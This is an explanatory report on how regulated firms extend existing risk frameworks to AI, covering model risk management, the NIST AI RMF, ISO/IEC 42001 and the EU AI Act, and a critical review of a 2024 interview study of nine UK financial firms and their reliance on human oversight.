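# Organisational readiness for AI risk management: what interviews with practitioners show about gaps in existing frameworks

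## How regulated firms manage risk, and what interviews can show about it

Organisational readiness for AI risk management is the extent to which an organisation's existing risk framework, staff and controls can handle the AI it uses or plans to use. A risk framework here means the steps, roles, committees and rules through which an organisation manages risk. Banks, insurers, hospitals and infrastructure operators had such frameworks long before they had much AI, in part because regulators required them. Most are now extending their existing framework to cover AI instead of building a second one. Much of the evidence on whether this is adequate comes from researchers and regulators who asked the people doing the work.

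### Managing all the risks together

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's risks together under one set of policies, instead of department by department. Dealing with bad loans, a flooded data centre or a lawsuit draws on the same budget and the same senior managers' time, and a department that looks only at its own risks cannot tell how they rank against those of other departments. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), a study of the UK financial sector, adds that ERM often requires a dedicated risk team, which works through directives and audits.

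The everyday tool is the risk register, a list of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, who owns the problem and what they are doing about it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how registers from individual systems and units feed a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. The registers are hard to combine because they use different scales. An engineer records the severity of a software flaw, while a treasurer records a loss in pounds. NIST's bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), recommends restating technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can weigh them against non-technical ones. That conversion can be awkward for AI, because it is not obvious what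 to enter for, say, a chatbot that gives a customer wrong advice one time in five hundred.

Within the framework, firms follow a risk cycle in which they identify, assess, respond to and monitor risks. McGee finds wide agreement in the literature on these four steps, and a persistent complaint that organisations treat them as a linear process that ends. Monitoring should reveal new risks, which restart the cycle. A firm can respond to a risk in four ways: avoid it by dropping the activity, mitigate it with controls, transfer it (usually through insurance) or accept it.

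Most of this assumes that the firm can foresee a risk. McGee's review also covers reactive risk management, which means dealing with risks as they arise. Several scholars think this matters more as uncertainty grows. A framework devoted almost entirely to prior approval has few ways to deal with risks that the firm did not foresee.

The three lines of defence divide the work among people with different incentives. The first line runs the activity and owns its risk; in a bank this could be the lending team. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who oversee the first line and do not sell loans themselves. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do what the policies require. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends the same principle to AI developers, with an internal and an external audit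 team providing two independent chances to catch a deficiency. It also describes how financial institutions give each type of risk a single owner and have the owners meet regularly as a committee.

However, separation requires each line to have people who understand the activity well enough to challenge it. When the technology is new, the first line may employ nearly all of them.

### One bank model, from approval to monitoring

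Model risk management (MRM) is the practice of testing, approving and monitoring the models an organisation uses to make decisions. Banks have developed it furthest, and US supervisors issued guidance on it in 2011 and 2026. In a typical case, a bank might want a model that estimates how likely a personal loan applicant is to default within a year.

The lending team proposes the model and enters it in the bank's model inventory, with its purpose, its owner and the data behind it. The bank then assigns it a tier, which determines how heavily it is reviewed. A model that decides thousands of loans a month gets a heavier review than one that forecasts demand for office supplies. The developers write down how they built the model, which variables they chose and why, and where they expect it to fail.

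Validators from the second line, who had no part in building the model, now look for its weaknesses. They check the data for gaps, such as a period with no recession in it. They ask whether each variable has a sensible connection to default, test the model on past loans that the developers never used, and compare it with a simpler alternative. Their report goes to a committee, which can reject the model (avoidance) or approve it with conditions (mitigation). Typical conditions would be a limit on loan size, a new review after twelve months, and a rule that a loan officer decides every case close to the cut-off.

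That last condition is a form of human oversight, in which a person checks a system's outputs. McGee distinguishes oversight built into a system's operation from periodic audits of its outputs. The difference matters to applicants because a later audit does not help someone the model has already wrongly turned down.

Once the model is live, the bank compares its predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model places 10,000 borrowers in a band with a predicted default rate of 2%, so the bank expects about 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). A count of 260 would then be more than four standard deviations above the expected number and would need investigating. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the count varies more than this, and the bank's threshold for investigation has to allow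 for that. If the count passes the threshold, either the model is wrong or conditions have changed, and in both cases the model goes back to the committee. Internal audit checks that the validation happened, that the inventory is complete and that loan officers looked at the borderline cases.

The procedure depends on four easily overlooked features of the model. Validators can find out what each variable does. The model changes only when someone at the bank changes it. The bank's own staff built it, so they can inspect its files. And it only produces a number, which the bank acts on under its own rules.

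McGee's review cites work that finds MRM too detached from the rest of an organisation's risk structures, a criticism unrelated to how AI works. As a result, the people running ERM may hardly know about a model that its validators understand thoroughly.

### Three instruments written for AI

Organisations that want help with AI in particular mostly turn to three documents. Two are voluntary and one is law.

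The oldest is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under govern, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists policies, clear roles, an inventory of AI systems, executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and plans for the failure of a high-risk system supplied by a third party. To map a system is to establish what it is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, in enough detail for a first decision on whether to go ahead. To measure is to test it before deployment and regularly afterwards, with help from assessors who were not its front-line developers, and to record which risks the organisation cannot measure. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* summarises manage as setting priorities among the risks found, responding to them and recovering from them. Together, the four functions are close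 to the risk cycle with governance added. NIST says that the actions are not a checklist and that users may select among them, so two firms can both truthfully report that they use the framework even if their practices have little in common. McGee reports a related complaint, that the framework works more as a set of guiding principles than as a practical tool. NIST added a profile for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) in July 2024, published a concept note for critical infrastructure in April 2026, and is now revising the framework itself.

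ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is also voluntary, but organisations can be certified against it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the other two instruments by analysing the documents. The standard requires a management system for AI that includes policies, responsibilities, a risk assessment and, where a system could seriously affect people, an assessment of those effects. Organisations must plan, carry out, check and correct this work in a repeating cycle. An annex specifies 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies issue the certificate, typically for three years with annual audits. Dhiman stresses that the standard governs the organisation's processes, not any particular system. A certificate is therefore evidence that a bank has a procedure for reviewing its credit model, but only indirect evidence that the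 model works well.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, including those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. The duty falls on the provider, broadly the firm that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name, so a bank that builds its own scoring system can be a provider. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the consolidated text, describes a continuous process over the system's whole life. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns from monitoring after release, and adopts measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Paragraph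 10 lets providers that already have risk management duties under other EU law extend their existing procedures to cover these requirements.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules after technical standards and national authorities fell behind schedule. The new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* repeats, are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and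 does not significantly change its design could stay outside Article 9 for years. Firms therefore adopted the practices that interviewees have described so far either in anticipation of this duty or for other reasons.

The Act and ERM also differ in whose risk they cover. McGee defines risk from the organisation's perspective, as the effect of an uncertain event on business goals, whereas Article 9 concerns harm to people. If a credit model treated one group of applicants unfairly and nobody ever found out, that would be a serious risk under Article 9 but would barely appear on a register that records only losses to the bank. The AI Frontiers commentary argues more generally that most risk management techniques were developed to protect a particular person or company, while some of the worst AI risks fall on outsiders. A firm with excellent ERM can therefore still miss those risks.

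### Four properties that may strain a framework

NIST holds that the risks of AI systems are in many ways unique compared with those of traditional software. Four properties are often cited as the reason. These explanations are still claims at this point, and later sections test them against cases.

Opacity is the most familiar problem. McGee's review treats transparency as a key model-level risk and cites an argument that complex, opaque systems can undermine model risk management. In the loan example, validators ask what each variable does, but nobody can answer in those terms for a network with billions of parameters. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that a black-box model does not make the management of its risk opaque. A bank can limit what a system can access and check its outputs without understanding how it works internally. These controls help with containment but are less useful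 when a rejected applicant asks for the reason.

A second claim is that AI changes after deployment. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A system may learn from new data, its supplier may swap in a new version, or staff may find uses for it that no committee considered. AI Frontiers adds that new models arrive every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. In each case, the approval covers the system that the validators saw, and a yearly review may come too late to catch the change.

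Using outside suppliers also makes AI risk harder to manage. NIST observes that people responsible for one part of an AI system's lifecycle often cannot fully see or control the other parts. A bank that licenses a language model did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect it. Its validators can test the outputs, but the developers they would normally question work for another company.

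Autonomy matters most for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks over several steps by taking actions, with limited human direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and in a framework for its examiners the OCC (2026) gives a useful example. A simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Classifying systems by technical complexity would get these two the wrong way round. The OCC suggests looking instead at the possible consequences, how much agency the bank has handed over and how closely people watch. (Its document speaks of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI after an executive order of autumn 2026.)

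The scholars McGee reviews disagree about how much these properties matter. Steimers and Schneider argue that existing risk processes for software are not ready for AI, while Lee, Floridi and Denev consider the foundations in financial firms reasonably sound but in need of specific changes. The OCC leans towards the second view. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI adds to or alters operational, compliance and credit risks that banks already manage. This guidance sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

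The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because almost nobody proposes abandoning the risk cycle. They differ over which steps fail and how badly, something practitioners are well placed to know.

### How an interview study works

There is no public list of the people who manage AI risk in firms, and firms do not open their risk committees to outsiders. Researchers therefore use purposive sampling, which means choosing people because they know the subject, such as heads of model risk at banks that use AI. Often they add snowball sampling, in which they ask each interviewee to suggest others. These methods find informed people quickly, but they do not give every firm a known chance of selection, which statistical inference requires.

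The interviews are usually semi-structured, which means the researcher asks a fixed list of open questions and is free to follow up. When asked "How does your firm decide whether an AI system may go live?", practitioners tend to describe the official procedure. They may reveal more if the researcher then asks "What happened the last time the answer was no?", because the question is about a specific case, though some may struggle to answer it.

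In thematic analysis, the researcher attaches a short label, or code, to each relevant passage in the transcripts, then groups the codes into themes, which form the findings. For example, one interviewee might complain that a vendor will not describe its training data, and another that the purchasing department calls the risk team only after signing the contract. The researcher might code these passages as "supplier secrecy" and "late involvement", and group both under a theme about lack of visibility. Another researcher could group them differently, so careful researchers have a second person code some of the transcripts independently, or include enough quotations for readers to judge the themes themselves.

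Researchers stop interviewing when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up nothing new. This rule is reasonable, but saturation depends on who is in the sample. Nine people who recommended one another may well run out of new things to say sooner than nine strangers would.

Interviews are good for finding out why a control exists, how staff get around it, and where two departments each think the other is in charge. One credible interview is enough to show that a practice exists somewhere, but not how common it is.

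### What a small sample can miss

McGee interviewed nine practitioners from different organisations. Even a random sample of nine firms from a large population can miss a practice that 20% of firms follow. Each firm has a 0.8 chance of lacking the practice, so the chance that all nine lack it is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

Suppose all nine firms share a practice. If a proportion p of all firms follow it, the chance of nine out of nine is p⁹. Setting this to 5% gives p = 0.05^(1/9), or about 72%, which is the one-sided 95% lower bound. Agreement among nine randomly chosen firms is therefore compatible with more than a quarter of the industry doing something else. This bound rises slowly as the sample grows.

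| Firms drawn at random | Chance of missing a practice that 20% follow | Chance of missing a practice that 10% follow | Lower bound on frequency if all share a practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13% | 39% | 72% |
| 15 | 4% | 21% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 90% |

Split results are even less informative about the whole population. If five of nine firms have a dedicated AI committee, the usual exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all firms with one runs from 21% to 86%, so a majority in the study may not be a majority in the population.

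Interview samples are not random, so these figures do not strictly apply, and the likely errors are large. Suppose that half of all firms have an AI committee, and that firms with one are three times as likely to agree to an interview, perhaps because they have something to show. About three quarters of interviewees will then come from firms with a committee. The chance that all nine do is 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, compared with 0.2% in a random sample. Snowballing can also reduce the number of independent observations. If nine interviewees come from three circles of colleagues who learned their habits from each other, the study may have closer to three independent observations than nine. With three, the lower bound for a unanimous practice falls from 72% to 37%.

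The remaining weakness is that interviews record what people report, and a larger sample would not fix this. A head of model risk knows the policy but may not know whether loan officers follow it when they are busy, and researchers seldom interview loan officers. People also have reasons to describe their own controls favourably, even when promised anonymity. It helps to interview staff from several lines of defence in the same firm and to read committee minutes, but both require access that firms rarely give to academics and that regulators can often demand.

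## Nine UK financial firms and their risk frameworks

Between June and August 2023, McGee interviewed nine people at nine UK financial firms about whether their existing risk frameworks could handle AI. The interviews lasted 36 to 75 minutes, and he posted the study in April 2024. ChatGPT had been public for little more than six months when he started, and all nine firms were wary of letting AI act on its own, so the details reflect conditions in 2023. His distinction between firms that kept their framework and firms that adapted it is less dated, because people still disagree about which approach generative AI requires.

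### Who the nine were

McGee wrote to public addresses and to contacts in the sector, looking for people who knew both their firm's AI and its risk management. Snowball sampling brought in three of the nine. He tested his questions in a pilot interview, asked everyone the same opening questions, then followed up more freely. He transcribed every interview word for word, let participants correct the transcripts, and grouped his codes into four themes: whether the framework was adequate, how the firm approached AI risk, what it did about its systems, and how it organised responsibility.

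| Firm | Business | Employees | Interviewee | AI use in 2023 | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asset management | 100+ | Regional manager | None | Avoided AI |
| B | Asset management | 100+ | Developer | Prediction models | Kept |
| C | Wealth management | 100+ | Developer | Prediction models, asset allocation | Kept |
| D | Asset management | 100+ | Investment manager | Prediction models, portfolio optimisation | Kept |
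| E | Asset management | 1,000+ | Digital enablement director | Back-office automation | Kept |
| F | Investment bank | 1,000+ | Product manager | Portfolio management, client relationships, trading strategies | Adapted |
| G | Financial planning | 1,000+ | Director | Auditing financial advice, client analytics, staff training | Adapted |
| H | Financial advice | 1,000+ | Senior manager | Back-office work, call summaries, client analytics, automated advice | Adapted |
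| I | Hedge fund | 1,000+ | Chief executive | Data management, client onboarding, trading strategies | Adapted |

The sample leans heavily towards firms that invest money. It includes no insurers or retail banks, and no interviewee described using AI to decide on loans or claims. McGee calls the lack of high-risk uses a crucial problem with his sample. The study therefore provides no evidence about systems like the credit model in the previous section.

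None of the nine interviewees worked in a risk team. McGee concedes that they may have known their firm's risk management imperfectly, but he expects this to matter little because he chose people with reasonable knowledge of it. That seems too generous for some questions, since a developer who knows which tests a model has to pass may not know whether AI appears on the enterprise risk register or what the board hears about it. McGee also interviewed only one person per firm, so he could not check their answers against a colleague's. This design doesn't support his view that each person's account reflects the whole firm "with reasonable certainty".

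He also thinks he probably did not reach saturation, although the last interviews brought up fewer new ideas. He warns that participants may have avoided sensitive topics, and that his own expectations, as an inexperienced researcher, distorted the direction of the interviews. He tried to compensate by keeping his questions broad and his codes literal, but he does not report having a second coder check them. With only nine firms in the study, a sizeable minority of firms elsewhere could do something different even where all nine agree, as calculated earlier.

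### Keeping the framework or adapting it

Firm A considered AI and decided not to use it, a response known in the risk cycle as avoidance. It already had models that worked and that its staff could understand, and it saw too little benefit in AI to justify giving up that transparency.

Four firms (B, C, D and E), which McGee calls Maintainers, kept their framework as it was. Three of them had added AI to models that already predicted markets. Their model risk management required extensive testing before use, and a person checked the outputs before the firm acted on them. Participants saw no reason why AI should change this. "Black box models have been going for 30 years," the developer at Firm B told McGee, adding that the holder of the regulatory licence is accountable for the black box in any case. The investment manager at Firm D was similarly relaxed, because a human override would catch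 a bad trade whether a person or a machine had generated it.

Firm E used a custom tool from Microsoft to automate back-office work. It too had adapted its risk management, but it had done so some years earlier, for robotic process automation (software that carries out clerical tasks by following fixed rules) rather than for AI. McGee treats the firm as an outlier and doubts that its experience would carry over to more sophisticated automation.

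The other four firms, which McGee calls Adaptors, put AI to new uses, such as summarising client calls or auditing the advice staff had given. He lists them as G, H, I and J, but there is no Firm J. The group is almost certainly F, G, H and I, because he quotes the participant from Firm F as an example of adaptation and credits that firm with specific changes.

| What the adapting firms changed | Which firms |
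|---|---|
| Human oversight, which they built into or redirected towards every new AI use | F, G, H, I |
| Training for the people who oversee AI | F, G, H, I |
| Contingency plans for system failure | F, G, H, I |
| Risk audits, with more of them and a closer focus on AI | H, I |
| Teams that mix AI developers and risk experts | G, I |
| Protocols and software that help explain a model | F, I |
| Data policy, to allow for more sensitive data | H |

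At Firm F, some of this adaptation may still have been a plan. Its product manager said that traditional frameworks "cannot be applied" and that the bank would like to customise its own "when we actually come to that point". This fits McGee's description of adaptation as gradual, and suggests that not all four firms had finished overhauling their frameworks.

All four participants from this group also wanted their firms to get better at reacting when something goes wrong. They put more weight on this because they doubted that a firm could foresee enough of what AI might do. The chief executive of Firm I asked for a "robust and timely lesson learned process" that settles in advance who deals with an incident and where the work ends. McGee supports this but admits that he learned little about how to design such a process, and he cites an argument by Qian, Fang and Gonzalez that relying too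 much on reaction is itself a risk.

The firms that adapted their frameworks made nearly all their changes to the second half of the risk cycle, response and monitoring. They barely changed identification and assessment, and participants described AI risk assessment as undeveloped, with no metrics for quantifying risks. Souza, in a paper that McGee reviews, considers existing model risk management a robust foundation for AI but thinks it needs better risk identification, data management and testing.

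This omission weakens the rest, because a firm that cannot say how likely or costly a failure is cannot rank it against other risks or tell whether its response is proportionate. It then has little choice but to apply the same response everywhere, which may partly explain why human oversight appeared in every new application.

### How much the split explains

McGee's explanation is that the existing framework covers AI inside an existing model, but AI in a new role strains it. This is plausible, but three features of the sample make it hard to test.

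All four adapting firms had more than a thousand employees, and none of the four smaller firms adapted. Size might account for much of the pattern, since large firms have more staff to write policies and more committees that request them. The interviewees' jobs also differed. Developers spoke for Firms B and C, which kept their frameworks, and they may think well of the tests their own models pass. A director and a chief executive spoke for Firms G and I, and they would hear more about regulators and reputation. McGee found that participants from the adapting firms were more aware of regulatory and reputational risks. He attributes this to the systems their firms used and says that other possible influences were beyond his scope.

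McGee's evidence that the four Maintainers were "well equipped" is also inconclusive. They had added nothing for AI, and their interviewees considered the existing controls adequate, but a firm that had overlooked a risk would give the same answers. To tell a well-equipped firm from one that had missed a risk, he would have needed a record of incidents or a test in which somebody tried to get a bad output past the controls.

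Finally, the split should probably be between AI systems rather than firms. Firms F and I used AI for trading strategies, much as the Maintainers did, alongside their newer applications. A firm can keep its procedure for one tool and change it for another.

People have continued to argue since 2023 about whether to keep existing controls, but their positions look more compatible when applied to particular uses. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) concludes that many existing controls, including model risk management and software testing and monitoring, still work for generative AI "at least for the current stage". *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) holds that traditional model risk management struggles with the complexity, unpredictability and opacity of very large models. A firm could accept both views if it kept the requirement to test but found that its validators learned little about a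 language model from their usual tests.

Practitioners seem to be settling on extending their current risk frameworks to cover AI. The Australian Actuaries Institute drew on an August 2025 workshop with 15 practitioners to develop an AI risk framework that sits within a firm's existing enterprise risk management. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, who held a workshop on AI in financial services in April 2026, described the sector's experience of risk management as a strong foundation but added that agentic systems raise new questions. All four Maintainers had already said that their risk practices would come under strain if AI gained more autonomy or dealt with clients.

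### Two tools in the same risk cycle

An example of each kind shows where the frameworks begin to fall short. The figures are invented, but the tools resemble those at Firms B, C, D and H.

Suppose a fund with £200 million replaces the formula in its share-ranking model with a neural network. The risk register already lists the risk that this model will predict badly and lose money. The network makes the reasons for a bad prediction harder to find, but the entry stays the same. To assess the risk, the fund tests both versions on twenty years of past data that was not used to build either. In the worst month the old model would have lost 6% and the new one 8%, or £12 million against £16 million. The fund then cuts every position by a quarter, which brings the 8% back to 6%, and a portfolio manager can still block any trade. The fund can monitor the model easily because it can see from market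 prices within weeks whether the predictions were right.

Every step works even though nobody can explain the network. McGee's participants from Firms B and C described further precautions of this kind. They said several people tested each model in different software, and the firms retested and recalibrated models as the data changed. Past data can still mislead, and a crash worse than anything in those twenty years would invalidate the estimate, as it would have invalidated the old model's.

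Suppose an advice firm buys a tool that summarises client calls for the client's file. An adviser who was not on the call may rely on that summary a year later. As before, the firm first asks what could go wrong. The tool might leave out that the client needs the money in two years, or record an instruction the client never gave. It might expose confidential details. Advisers might stop taking their own notes. Different departments are responsible for these risks, and probably no department has a suitable entry on its risk register.

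The framework no longer fits at the assessment stage. The firm can count errors in a trial, but the damage from an error depends on who reads the file and when. A missing sentence may be harmless in most files and ruinous in another. The firm has no equivalent of the £16 million for the tool, so it cannot say whether the tool deserves more attention than, for example, a weakness in its payment system.

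So the firm asks advisers to read each summary before saving it, which is the response McGee found everywhere. Its contingency plan is to go back to handwritten notes, which works as long as advisers can still take good ones. The participants from Firms G and H both mentioned reverting to manual systems.

Monitoring is the last step. Market outcomes won't reveal this tool's errors, so the firm has to look for them. Suppose the tool handles 2,000 calls a week and 1% of the saved summaries, or 20 a week, contain a serious error. An auditor who compares 50 summaries with the recordings each week has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of drawing none of the bad ones. If the auditor notices only half of the errors in the sample, the chance of a clean report rises to 78% (0.995⁵⁰).

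A bigger audit would help, but it would not show how many errors the auditors miss. If auditors find errors in 0.5% of the summaries they check, the true rate could be 0.5% with perfect auditors or 1% with auditors who miss half the errors. The firm can measure how many they miss by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many the auditors catch. McGee does not report that any of the firms did this.

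Comparing the two tools suggests a small amendment to his explanation. The novelty of an application matters less than whether its failures show up, without anyone looking for them, in something the firm already measures. A fund will notice that it has lost money, but an advice firm can easily miss an error in a file.

### What the firms had in common

McGee found human oversight at all eight firms that used AI; the ninth, Firm A, had none. At some firms a person checked outputs before they took effect, and at others staff audited them afterwards. Participants valued human oversight because a single control covered many problems. A reviewer can catch a factual error, a biased recommendation or a profanity without knowing what caused it. Firm H's senior manager said that "we've always got an advisor at some point in the process". That firm's AI uses included automated advice, so the adviser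 may have been the only check on a faulty recommendation before it reached a client.

Four participants, from Firms D, F, H and I, pointed out that this is flawed because people can be fooled by outputs that are convincing but wrong. One of them was the investment manager who had said that an override catches bad trades. He may have had different systems in mind, since an absurdly large trade is easier to spot than one false sentence in a fluent paragraph. Three years later, *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), from the IFoA, the professional body for UK actuaries, likewise says that AI outputs in finance can be useful, confident and wrong at the same time.

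The flaw is more serious than it first appears, because human oversight is both the response to the risk and the way the firm monitors it. Reviewers stop bad outputs, and the firm learns about errors from what they catch. When a reviewer misses a convincing error, both functions fail, because the output goes through and the firm records it as having passed. The participant from Firm G thought that oversight reduced the need for contingency plans. That is true of the errors reviewers catch, but the firm still needs a plan for the ones they miss.

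Participants from Firms G, H and I wanted to deal with this by using training to prepare overseers better, but McGee has no data on whether training helped.

Testing was the other shared activity, and participants saw it as a necessity under financial regulation. Most said it continued after launch. Their aim was predictability, since a firm can at least establish how a model behaves for a given input even if nobody can explain how it works. Firm F's product manager said automatic checks did not work well on complex AI source code, so people had to look at it. Firm H's senior manager said firms must create safe environments for testing external tools such as ChatGPT before exposing them to internal data.

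The firms also divided responsibility in the same way. Developers and product managers had the main responsibility because they understood the systems. A risk oversight team set the rules and carried out audits. At Firm F, risk experts sat on the committees that steered each product, and the firm's product manager said there was "no kind of centralised way of dealing with that yet".

This resembles the three lines of defence with two of the lines combined. In McGee's account, the team that writes the rules also audits compliance with them, and there is no mention of a separate internal audit function. Perhaps the firms had one that the interviewees never dealt with, which a member of a risk team would have known. Firm C's developer described another weakness. Oversight committees found complex models hard to follow, so the developer explained in detail how they worked. This helped, but it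 meant the committees relied on the developer's knowledge to check the developer's own work. The mixed teams at Firms G and I might reduce that dependence if the risk specialists learn enough to disagree with the developers.

### Why firms become alike and why they differ

McGee explains the common practices with institutional theory. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that organisations in an established field grow more similar as they try to change. They name three processes. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, through shared training and networks. According to the summary of their argument in the podcast Talking About Organizations' *Institutional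 Isomorphism*, organisations can converge for the sake of legitimacy, whatever the effect on performance.

Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells an example that the two sociologists observed first-hand. WNET, a New York public television station, lost much of its government funding under the Reagan administration. It had many small, autonomous departments, and its consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern. It ended up looking like any other broadcaster. The explanation for this change does not depend on whether its programmes improved.

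McGee attributes the similarities among the nine firms mainly to coercion. Participants connected testing and oversight with regulation. Rules on model risk require robust testing and clearly defined roles, and after the 2008 financial crisis the UK and other countries made firms and their managers more accountable for decisions. When a human signs off an output, the regulator has someone to hold responsible. These older rules on models and accountability made the firms alike. Five participants complained that regulation was slow and sporadic, but their complaint was about rules for AI.

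Imitation is another plausible influence. Every participant said they had no best practice to guide them, and this kind of uncertainty leads organisations to copy one another. Firms F, G and H brought in third parties to help develop their risk principles. McGee does not identify these third parties, but if they were consultants who advised several firms, they could have spread the same model among them. He reports signs of influences other than regulation, but too few to confirm any of them across the sample. He leaves out normative pressure, which seems likely to matter in a field where staff share qualifications and move between employers.

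Contingency theory explains the differences. It holds that no control system is best for every organisation, because the right one depends on circumstances. McGee uses a refinement of the theory from *When One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Mikes and Kaplan, 2015), which adds the type of risk to the circumstances that matter. That paper draws on a ten-year field project and more than 250 interviews with senior risk officers. In McGee's study, using AI in an existing model brings different risks from using it in a new role, so firms manage the two uses differently.

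Used together like this, the two theories could accommodate any result, because institutional theory explains agreement between firms and contingency theory explains disagreement. McGee acknowledges that the theories conflict and combines them for that reason, since he wants to explain both similarity and difference. The combination would be informative only if it predicted which practices converge.

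One prediction is that firms should be alike where financial regulation already sets requirements and vary elsewhere. His findings fit this fairly well. Oversight, testing and defined responsibilities were common to all, while software for explaining models, more frequent audits and mixed teams each appeared at only two of the four adapting firms. But this pattern was identified in the data afterwards, so it needs testing on a new sample.

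### Does agreement show that a practice works?

McGee concludes that the practices all the firms shared "may constitute areas of best practice" for managing AI risk in finance. Contingency theory rules out a single best practice for everybody, so he keeps his recommendations basic and expects firms to tailor them. Because the sample is small, he offers them as tentative guidance, not as a framework to follow exactly. Many people who write guidance for firms infer best practice from shared practice with less hesitation, which raises the question of how much agreement among firms supports that inference.

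How strongly agreement among firms suggests that a practice works depends on how readily they would agree on one that didn't. Suppose a practice starts with a 50% chance of working. In a market where firms choose freely and tend to abandon what fails, perhaps 90% of them would follow an effective practice and 60% an ineffective one. If eight out of eight firms follow it, and each decided independently, the odds that it works rise by a factor of (0.9/0.6)⁸, or about 26, which brings the probability to 96%.

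If a regulator requires the practice, almost every firm follows it whether or not it works, say 99% of firms if it does and 98% if it does not. Agreement among the same eight firms then multiplies the odds that the practice works by (0.99/0.98)⁸, or 1.08, which raises the probability from 50% to 52%. Copying has a similar effect. If one firm chose freely and the other seven copied it, there is only one independent decision to learn from, and the probability rises to 60%. These percentages are assumptions, but any plausible set would show that agreement is very weak evidence when firms had little choice about it.

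McGee's own explanation undermines this step in his argument, because the more regulation accounts for the convergence, the less evidence it provides about whether the practices work.

Regulators' experience is a fair argument for oversight. They introduced the accountability rules after a financial crisis, and a requirement based on lessons from failure deserves more trust than a fashion. But their experience was with the systems in use at the time, and having more firms comply with the rules does not strengthen the argument.

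A second defence is that firms lose money when their controls fail, so bad practices should disappear over time. This is partly convincing for the funds' prediction models, because people have overridden such models for decades and a fund has had a chance to notice if its overrides were useless. Even there, losses do little to weed out practices that fail only in rare events. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management the Revealing Hand*, report the criticism by the writer Nassim Taleb and others that almost all financial risk models failed to signal the huge losses of the global financial crisis. Firms throughout the industry used such models and had strong incentives to get them right.

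Selection hardly works for a tool that writes text, because the errors that reviewers miss go unrecorded. The firm sees only the mistakes its reviewers caught and concludes that reviewing is effective. Firms may have come to trust oversight because it worked for trading models, then extended that trust to summaries and advice, where nobody had yet tested it.

Research on other corporate policies uses the term *means–ends decoupling* for companies that carry out a policy without achieving its purpose. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies the idea to corporate social responsibility and urges researchers to ask what companies' activities accomplish instead of whether companies implement them. An older worry is that firms adopt a policy on paper and ignore it, but *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes growing pressure on organisations to bring practice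 into line with policy. Human oversight in finance could easily be a case of means–ends decoupling. McGee's interviews are reasonable evidence that people at these firms reviewed AI outputs, but they don't include a count of what the reviewers missed.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight of high-risk systems, states that the conditions for effective oversight are still not understood and that oversight can fail easily. It also notes that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of such systems. Once that duty applies, surveys of high-risk systems in the EU should find human oversight nearly everywhere, but by the reasoning above, this will be very weak evidence that oversight works.

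The eight firms may not have shared one form of human oversight. The term covers a portfolio manager blocking a trade, an adviser skimming a summary and an auditor sampling last month's files, and McGee notes that the details varied from firm to firm. Mikes and Kaplan see the same problem in ERM research as a whole, where studies of impact are inconsistent and inconclusive, they argue, because researchers have not adequately specified how firms use ERM. If firms mean different things by ERM or by oversight, comparing those that have it with those that don't reveals little.

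McGee builds his recommendations on what the firms shared and sets them out in two diagrams, one for the process of managing risk and one for the organisation around it. The process depends on human oversight and continuous testing. The organisation depends on responsibility close to the models, a risk team that sees the whole firm, and open communication between the two. A firm that lacks any of these would do well to ask why, since they cost little compared with a serious failure and regulators are likely to expect most of them.

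He says that much remains to be worked out, including how to assess AI risks, how best to arrange oversight and testing, and how to manage the high-risk uses that his sample lacked. He proposes larger surveys and detailed case studies of single firms. Surveys would show how common each practice is, but finding out whether a practice works would take case studies in which the firm lets researchers count the errors its reviewers missed.

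## Two studies of fifteen professionals on obstacles outside the technology

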